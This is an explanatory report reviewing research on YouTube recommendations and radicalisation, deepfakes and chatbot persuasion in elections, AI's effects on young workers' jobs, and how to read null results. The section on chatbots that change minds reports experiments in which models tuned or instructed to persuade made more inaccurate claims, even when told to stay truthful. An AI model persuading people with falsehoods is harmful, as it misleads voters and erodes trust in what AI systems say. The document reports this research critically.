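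The results from the automated accounts are compatible with this. YouTube's recommendations seem to reflect an account's viewing history, which is purely partisan for the automated accounts but mixed for most people. The home page, where Haroon's team found the strongest effect, also draws more on past viewing than the sidebar does.

### More of the same

Brown and colleagues found strong evidence of rabbit holes. Whether people chose videos freely or followed a rule, the political slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. Earlier videos mattered much less, and the last two mattered most.

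Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,181 Americans whose browsers they monitored, with consent, between July and December 2020. They classed some channels as extremist and others as "alternative", a milder category. When people watched an alternative channel, 47.9% of the recommendations beside the video were for alternative channels. When they watched an extremist channel, 41.1% were for extremist channels. Recommendations of either kind were very rare beside other videos, which made up 96.4% of everything people watched.

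Viewers who want to stop getting far-right recommendations on YouTube can do so quite easily, but this doesn't help those who want to keep watching far-right videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts a far-right viewing history and then switched them to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They stayed longer on the home page, especially for accounts with a long far-right history.

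### Whether recommendations grow more extreme

People were alarmed by the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos, and several teams have tested it directly. Brown and colleagues did not find this pathway. As people followed recommendations, the range of political views they saw narrowed, but both Democrats and Republicans moved towards moderately conservative videos rather than their own extremes. The algorithm may favour such videos, or YouTube may have more of them.

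The team's 2022 analysis also found exceptions. A small minority of participants, 14 of 527 (about 3%), ended up with recommendations that were both unusually narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Each participant had followed a rule for only 20 clicks, so the result describes a short stretch of viewing.

Haroon and colleagues found that recommendations became more extreme along the recommendation trail by a statistically significant but very small amount. The share from channels listed as "problematic" also grew, especially for very-right accounts. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. The lists include both Intellectual Dark Web and QAnon conspiracy channels, so an account could count towards the 36.1% without encountering a violent extremist.

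Hosseinmardi and colleagues argued that, without a counterfactual, we cannot know from biased recommendations whether the algorithm made things worse. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022, deliberately including many heavy far-right viewers. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed only recommendations. One played the top sidebar video, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random video from the home page.

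The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it changed little as the accounts followed more recommendations.

Careful researchers can reach conclusions that sound opposed partly because they measure different things. Suppose a viewer would choose far-right videos 60% of the time, and 40% of their recommendations are far right. An audit would find that YouTube recommends a great deal of far-right material to that viewer, while Hosseinmardi's method would find that it recommends less than the viewer would choose.

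But that method treats the real person's viewing as a measure of preference. If recommendations in 2017 had shaped which channels a viewer followed, as X's algorithm did with accounts, an experiment that began with their 2021 history would count that influence as the viewer's own preference.

### A French audit of the starting point

Nearly all of this work is American. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) examined YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its automated accounts ran more than 12,000 sessions with no viewing history. In each session, the account picked a random video from the news section, and autoplay chose the next four.

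About 99% or more of the recommendations of politicians with a clear party position were for those on the far left or far right. This held in each of the paper's analyses, though their counts differ. These politicians already dominated at the first step and gained only slightly after that. Recommendations of established news outlets fell by 28.6% over the five steps, while recommendations of videos made for YouTube by politicians and independent creators rose by 27.5%.

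Figeac and colleagues found that, of the 1,000 channels YouTube recommended most, only five belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre. This is evidence of a tilt towards the extremes, but hardly of a pathway to them, since there was little escalation. The researchers could not determine whether YouTube favoured politicians at the extremes or whether moderates had made fewer popular videos. The far-left group included Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a well-known presidential candidate, and seeing a candidate's videos during an election is not the same as falling into extremism. Still, an audit that only looked for escalation would have missed this tilt.

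### Who watches extremist channels

Chen and colleagues found that a small, dedicated audience did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Of their participants, 15.4% watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched at least one from an extremist channel, but 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of such channels, and many viewers arrived through links on other sites.

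Participants who had scored high for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more of this material in 2020 than other participants did. Their sexism therefore came before the viewing that Chen's team recorded, although earlier viewing may have contributed to it.

Chen and colleagues found that only 3% of people who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel watched a video from one because YouTube recommended it. They treat this figure as a lower bound. If it held for the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube, it would amount to more than seven million people in under six months. The 3% in Brown's early analysis measured something different, which was how extreme a set of recommendations became.

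Non-subscribers who watched any extremist videos averaged about two seconds a week. This figure may understate the effect of recommendations, because viewers they drew in might well have subscribed and so left the non-subscriber group. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that YouTube had already radicalised the most susceptible people before 2019.

### Whether the videos change opinions

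An extreme recommendation matters mainly if it changes what someone thinks or does. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested for such changes in 8,883 people using a site built to look like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations that the team had rearranged. After each video, some participants saw a balanced set of two videos from each side, while others saw a slanted set of three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

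The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, making liberals' viewing 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points less liberal. They had almost no effect on opinions, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started on a conservative video moved 0.05. The starting video affected moderates more than the slant of the recommendations did, so these videos could change opinions and the experiments could detect it.

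In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed choice and showed some people a series of increasingly extreme videos on the minimum wage. Even this had minimal effects. They also found that, on the real site, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

The experiments partly addressed the 2019 problem, because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and radicalisation, where it happens, probably takes months. The researchers also avoided white nationalism, jihadist propaganda and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. That was surely right, but it means they tested the theory on subjects where few people fear the most serious harm.

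In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. Among those with enough viewing data, 52 had become markedly more extreme. The videos they watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more anger than those watched by people whose views had stayed much the same.

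Angry people may seek out angry videos, and the researchers did not record what YouTube recommended, so this is a correlation. The timing also does not fit a radicalisation pathway very well, because the anger in the videos the 52 people watched fell by about 30% over the year.

### What far-right activists describe

People who became extremists often say that YouTube contributed. *Red pill stories* (Karas, 2025) is a study of members of Patriotic Alternative, one of Britain's largest fascist organisations. Karas, a criminologist at City St George's, University of London, searched 1,101 hours of the group's broadcasts from 2019 to 2023, along with articles on its website, for accounts of how members came to their beliefs. The paper analyses 40 stories told by 34 people, although the university's announcement, by Eve Lacroix, describes 40 activists.

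Social media was important in 33 of the stories, and 27 mentioned YouTube. Karas reports that "multiple activists" specifically described recommendations or autoplay, so 27 is not a count of people who blamed the algorithm. One activist, who called himself Horus, had looked up "cultural Marxism" on YouTube, and autoplay then took him to a speech on a channel run by the far-right British National Party. He said he would never have clicked on it. Another was folding washing when YouTube moved on to a video featuring the maker of a neo-Nazi propaganda film.

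These stories are limited as evidence. The activists told them to one another, often years later, and Karas notes that such conversion stories tend to follow a shared template. He studied only people who joined, so we can't tell how many others saw the same videos and lost interest. Horus also made his search before autoplay had any effect, so it is hard to separate his interests from YouTube's influence.

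The experiments could not have found these people, though, because a study of a few thousand ordinary viewers will contain few future neo-Nazis, if any. An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a handful of people. The stories also describe a specific mechanism, and in a Byline Times report, Karas called the algorithm's role in these journeys "undeniable". The algorithm does seem to have contributed in some of these cases, but we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

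The activists themselves say that YouTube no longer leads people to the far right as it did a few years ago, and Horus said that autoplay "used to be great". YouTube has also removed some of the channels involved, including that of the group's founder, Mark Collett, in 2021.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence for rabbit holes is strong. Researchers found them among American viewers of all political leanings in 2020, and the French audit in 2022 found that YouTube tended to recommend more of whatever type of source or politician the account had just watched. Echo chambers are mild for most viewers and much stronger for people who watch little except partisan politics, although viewers' own choices explain much of the effect in both cases.

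The evidence is against the idea that YouTube's recommendations have radicalised the average American viewer since 2020. They may still radicalise a few viewers, but none of these studies followed enough susceptible people for long enough to find out. Much of the evidence comes from desktop browsers, so it may not apply to phones, and the newest of the audits is several years old.

Whether YouTube radicalised many people before 2019 is still unresolved. The comment data and some of the activists' stories suggest that it played a part, while the browsing records suggest that viewers mostly already had those tastes. Outside researchers can't rerun the old algorithm, so new audits won't settle the question. YouTube's records of what it recommended in those years might settle it, if the company kept them and a regulator could require it to share them.

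The recommendation system may also be the wrong target for regulators concerned about extremist channels today. If most of these channels' views come from subscribers and many viewers arrive through outside links, the channels would keep most of their audience under a rule against extreme recommendations. Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube still hosts these channels and helps them profit from their viewers, which depends on what the company allows on its site.

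## Has generative AI disrupted elections and jobs as people feared?

Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images, audio and video on request, whereas feed algorithms choose among things people have already made. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many people have feared that generative AI would flood elections with convincing fakes and put large numbers of people out of work.

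Generative AI has not disrupted elections or jobs on the scale people feared. But researchers have shown in experiments that chatbots can change political views, and young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are falling behind. Several of the reassuring findings are quickly becoming outdated.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. Many expected the 2024 US presidential race to be the "first AI election", with voters swamped by deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and invented evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

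In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the forecast with actual cases. They reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what the same fake would have cost to make without AI.

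They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to protect themselves from the government. The other 39 were four financial scams and 35 attempts to mislead people about politics. Each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

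People who wanted to mislead voters mostly did it without AI. In India, for example, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing tools already make possible, was small. They argue that getting false content to people who will believe it has always been harder than making it, and that those people mostly agree with the message already.

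The count has some weaknesses. It covers only cases that journalists noticed, although the German Marshall Fund's list for the 2024 elections, which started in September 2023, also had only 133 entries. The two researchers had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were evaluating their own forecast. They also counted fakes without measuring their effect on voters, although 35 known cases worldwide is few for something that was supposed to destabilise societies.

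Their cost estimates also don't account for how cheap AI has become. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and $1. A few hundred dollars per fake is a trivial sum for one fake but not for ten thousand. Hardly anyone did the same, perhaps because the consultant who commissioned the audio faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. If so, enforcement of existing law is part of the reason the feared disruption did not happen.

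### Chatbots that change minds

Generative AI can be used to argue with people through chatbots as well as to fool them with deepfakes. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, and David Rand was a senior author of both papers.

Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). In the US, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Even the American effects were larger than researchers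 usually find for video adverts.

The *Science* experiments were much bigger and concerned issues rather than candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and the instructions given to them made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using larger models, which many people worry about.

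These methods worked by getting the model to produce more information, but they also made it less accurate. Rand says in Science News's *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model pushed to supply as many facts as possible seems to run short of true ones. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai add, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, that this can happen even when a model is told to stay truthful.

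### How both findings can be true

Kapoor and Narayanan's deepfake counts covered what people did with AI in 2024, mostly images, audio and video, while the two teams' experiments measured how much a chatbot can persuade someone who has agreed to talk with it. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the researchers can't be sure the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

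Outside an experiment, a chatbot can persuade only the people who use it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined records of people's conversations with AI and found that political questions made up between 5% and 18%. Most of these users wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and relatively few asked whom to vote for.

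If all of those 8% had talked with a chatbot as persuasive as the pro-Harris model, and every chatbot had argued for the same candidate, the average shift across all adults would be roughly 0.08 × 3.9, or about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. The true figure is probably lower, since most of these people only wanted facts and rival campaigns can use the same tools. Still, 0.3 points could matter in a very close race, and the 8% could grow.

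The 8% may also understate exposure, because people can read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Campaigns have noticed, and groups on both the left and the right now study what chatbots tell people about candidates. A database of deepfakes would not record voters' exposure to these summaries and chatbot answers.

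### The 2026 midterms

AI was far more visible in the US midterm campaign than it had been two years earlier. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 33 adverts made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the totals were 220 adverts and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 spent in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua.

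Some of the adverts were plainly deceptive, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". But the project counted any advert it could confirm had used AI, so the $137 million includes harmless uses. It is also an undercount, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. In the September count, 78% of the spending went on adverts with no disclaimer.

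AI-assisted adverts do not seem to have decided much in the 2026 US midterms. Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending on them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026), but Republicans lost badly. Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology, Javaid (2026) reported for the US public broadcaster NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

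This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its adverts. The result does fit the 2020 experiment in which removing political adverts from Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect. It also rules out the most dramatic forecasts, in which fakes overwhelm an election.

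Election results and counts of adverts and deepfakes would not show whether voters are gradually losing trust in genuine footage. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. Politicians could then dismiss a real but embarrassing recording as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about AI misinformation, list this among the technology's real dangers.

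### What economists have found about jobs

Forecasts about jobs have been at least as alarming. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025), more than 70% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

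In October 2025, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution examined the mix of occupations across the US workforce for signs that AI was automating jobs at scale. If it was, they reasoned, the occupations most at risk would employ fewer people. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

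Two months earlier, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had reported a more worrying result. They used payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for changes affecting whole firms. Experienced workers showed no such decline.

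These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp fall in their employment would hardly alter the national mix of jobs. Employers also seem to be adjusting by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff. This changes the totals more slowly, because most existing workers keep their jobs.

It also makes the harm hard for workers themselves to report. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a July and August 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. This is good evidence against mass layoffs. But a graduate who applied for a job that an employer decided not to fill has not lost a job, and would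 rarely know that AI was the reason.

### The 2026 updates on jobs

The Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment across the whole economy, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that this gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, measured the same way at both dates. They had estimated 13% in their first version and 16% in their November 2025 revision, but they changed their method along the way, so the rise from 13% to 19% overstates the growth.

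The 19% is also a relative shortfall, not a 19% fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a 19% shortfall. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates, a rival explanation, had peaked. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist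 with them. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

Other economists disagree about whether young people are worse off. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to measure unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because workers were taking longer to find new jobs.

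The studies disagree partly because they compare different groups. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons include all recent graduates, many of whom go into work that AI has barely affected, while both Kaymak and Brynjolfsson's team sort workers by occupation. A problem confined to some occupations would look smaller in Fairlie and Wu's comparisons. Even so, their result is a reason to doubt that graduates as a whole are in trouble.

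### Findings that went out of date

Kapoor and Narayanan's count was probably a fair description of 2024, but it would have been a very poor predictor of how much campaigns would use AI in 2026. Their broader argument, that cheap fakes rarely change minds, has held up much better.

Evidence on persuasion has changed even faster. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than ordinary people and could not match professional debaters. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported the opposite, comparing AI with ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. A regulator who had dismissed the risk because humans argued better would have been right at first but would have had to reconsider within a few years.

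The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now regularly updates the payroll figures, so a regulator can see whether the gap for young workers is still growing. Researchers who study what chatbots tell voters have no comparable series. Nagler's analysis relied partly on conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, and the chatbot companies hold the rest.

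## What can a study that finds no effect rule out?

Several of the best-known studies of feeds found no effect. Whether they should reassure a regulator depends on what effects they could have detected, because a study can easily miss a real one.

Researchers often mistake a statistically nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant result. It estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real one. Economists make the same mistake. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates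 failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

### How small an effect a study can detect

Suppose researchers randomly split Facebook users between two feeds and later ask how much they dislike the other party. The groups' average answers will differ slightly even if the feeds have no effect, because the groups contain different people. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, and the result is null if the interval includes zero.

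Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the smallest effect a study would detect that often is its minimum detectable effect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the result below the threshold half the time. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the study to detect it 80% of the time.

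If researchers split N people evenly and measure the outcome in standard deviations, the standard error is about 2/√N. The minimum detectable effect is therefore:

2.8 × 2/√N

A study of 20,000 people can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. With 2,000 people, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers need four times as many people to halve the smallest detectable effect.

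*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, points out that a study can still detect smaller effects. It misses them more often, but an experiment with 20,000 people would detect a true effect of 0.02 standard deviations about 29% of the time.

Researchers can also detect smaller effects than the formula suggests by asking people the same questions before the experiment, which lets them account for much of the ordinary variation between people. For 23,377 people, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.037 s.d., but Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect a change of 0.019 s.d. in affective polarisation.

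Whether 0.04 s.d. is small depends on the harm. For affective polarisation in the US, it is roughly two years' growth. Standard deviations can also mislead when a few cases account for most of the total. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) inflated the download counts of some software packages to see whether other people would then download them more. The study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.03 s.d., but because downloads vary so much between packages, it could rule out only an increase of more than 73% in average downloads. Viewing of extremist YouTube channels is also concentrated among very few people, so an effect that looks negligible in standard deviations could be a large proportional increase.

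A null result is much more useful if researchers state how large an effect it rules out. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. If the data don't, the result is inconclusive.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) is a good example of a study that reports what its null results can rule out. The researchers found no difference in the reach of the political posts they compared. They reported that they could rule out differences larger than 0.49 on their scale for posts about Donald Trump and 0.51 for posts about Israel and Palestine, but that smaller ones remained possible. For posts about the US immigration agency ICE, they had very few accounts and the interval ran from −0.67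 to 0.73, so regulators can learn almost nothing about TikTok from that null result.

### How far a null result should change a belief

If a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a feed causes a harm of a certain size, and a study with 80% power to detect that harm and a 5% false-positive rate finds no effect, the regulator's estimate should fall to 24%. In 100 such cases, the harm would be real in 60, and the study would miss it in 12 of them. In the other 40, the study would correctly find no effect in 38. The harm would therefore be real in 12 of the 50 cases where the study found no effect, or 24%.

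With 20% power, the study would miss the harm in 48 of the 60 cases where it exists. Those 48 would be more than half of the 86 null results, so belief that the harm is real should fall only from 60% to about 56%. The regulator would learn almost nothing, even though the headline would be the same as for a study with higher power.

Independent studies that find no effect can quickly lower the probability that a harm exists, if the studies are powerful. A second such study with 80% power should lower the regulator's belief in the harm from 24% to about 6%.

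In this calculation, the harm either has the stated size or is absent. Someone concerned about a smaller harm has to repeat the calculation using the study's lower power to detect it.

How much we can learn from a null result also depends on how likely the effect was before the study. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) estimates that, in psychology before its recent reforms, a null result was 93% likely to be correct and a significant result only 44% likely. The estimate assumes that only 10% of the effects psychologists tested were real, so guessing "no effect" without running a study would have been right 90% of the time. With the assumed power of 35%, a null result raised that to just 93%.

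### Harms too rare for a study to catch

If researchers follow 20,000 users of a platform and none of them suffers a particular severe harm, such as recruitment by a violent group, the true rate may still be above zero. A rate of 3 in 20,000 would give about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size, so 3 in 20,000 is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. On a platform with 200 million users, that rate would mean 30,000 people harmed.

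This calculation is known as the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of people studied. Drug regulators require it when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 users were under 18, the upper limit for that group would be 3 in 1,000.

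The figure of 30,000 is the most the data allow, and the true number could be zero. But the rule assumes researchers would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. A survey two months after a feed changed would probably miss someone who joined a violent group a year later.

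Rare harms are even harder to study if they also happen to people who don't use the platform. Suppose 3 in 20,000 people would suffer the harm without the platform, and the platform doubles that rate. By the same arithmetic, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect the increase reliably, far more than took part in any of the 2020 Meta experiments on attitudes.

An average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of users. If a feed moved one user in 100 by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 s.d. An experiment with 20,000 people can reliably detect only effects at least four times that size. People seem to differ a lot in how they respond to social media. *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a study in which young adults took a week's break. On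 average, symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% and anxiety by 16.1%, but one of the researchers described "wildly different reactions" among the participants.

### Weeks of quitting and years of use

A statistically powerful study can still test something other than the harm people fear. Most experiments on social media ask regular users to stop or cut down for a few weeks, whereas critics worry about what happens when people start using it and continue for years.

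Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses teenagers' mental health to explain how a study of quitting can miss harm from joining. Suppose a girl starts using social media at 14 and gets into the habit of comparing herself with others. If she stops for three weeks at 16, she may keep the habit, in which case an experiment would find little benefit from quitting even though joining had harmed her. To test whether joining causes harm, researchers would have to compare 16-year-olds who had used social media for two years with 16-year-olds who had never used it. In practice, they compare two groups that have both used it for two years, one of which has just taken a short break.

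Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, make the same point with the language-learning app Duolingo. Long-time users who stopped for a week would hardly lose any fluency, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. The researchers call this dependence on past exposure hysteresis. It is one explanation for the results on X, where switching the algorithm on changed opinions and switching it off did not change them back.

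Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that long-term smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and tend to gain weight, so a two-week trial might suggest that smoking is good for people.

Longer studies might not find larger effects, however. Felton acknowledges that people who quit social media may feel better for a while and then return to their usual mood.

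### People influence one another

When one person leaves a platform, their friends stay on it. Felton compares this to one person giving up cigarettes in a cramped apartment building full of heavy smokers. Quitting may do that person little good, because they still breathe everyone else's smoke, but they would benefit much more if the whole building quit. Felton stresses that the analogy is about the scale of the change and doesn't imply that social media is as harmful as smoking.

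A teenager who quits social media for a study may still see posts on friends' phones, or be left out because the friends arrange everything online. Researchers call these effects spillovers. They can leave both the treatment and control groups exposed to much of the suspected harm.

A nationwide Facebook experiment shows how large spillovers can be. Some American users saw a message that let them tell others they had voted and see how many people had done so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this led directly to 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through users' friends. The second figure is less certain, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) points out that the original analysis of friends' votes did not properly account for the direct effects. A later study corrected the problem and, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, replicated the findings.

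Spillovers also mattered in an experiment on celebrity messages against hate, which included 73,136 X users in Nigeria. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports that the messages cut hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%. But for the accounts whose audiences the messages reached most, reposts of hateful content fell by more than half. Researchers who measured only what participants posted would have missed this larger effect.

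The usual solution is to randomise whole clusters of connected people, such as schools or groups of friends, so that people in the treatment group mostly interact with one another. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes how researchers did this on a social platform and detected effects that tests that randomised individual users had missed. Companies have long used such methods to test their own products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the Meta election studies assigned users individually.

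Cluster experiments have problems of their own. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that suggests larger effects per person when groups leave social media together, but only about a third of the other people in each group left. Assigning people by cluster also reduces statistical power, because people in the same cluster tend to be alike.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most experiments on individuals to underestimate social media's effects, but accept that some will overestimate them because spillovers can be beneficial. For instance, widespread use might put pressure on a company to remove harmful posts. Results from these experiments are still the right ones for some purposes, such as helping a person decide whether to take a break from social media.

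### Who takes part and how long the findings last

Researchers need consent, so they study people who volunteer. Felton notes that participants are typically adults, although most adolescents in the US and UK join social media before they are 13, when use may have longer-lasting consequences. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to volunteer.

A study can also overstate an effect when its participants differ from the wider population. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only active users of X, and they expect smaller effects among people who rarely use it.

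Most experiments also use samples from the US and Western Europe, according to a December 2025 working paper listed on the *Deactivation Experiment* page of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). The researchers have run pilots with 894 people in three countries and plan a global experiment. Until they finish it, a regulator elsewhere has to guess how far American results apply.

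Even a study of the right people can become outdated, because companies keep changing their products. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public does not know the timing or exact effects of most of the emergency changes Meta made during the chronological-feed experiment, so outside researchers can't correct for them. The experiment's null result therefore applies to a mixture of feeds that nobody can fully reconstruct.

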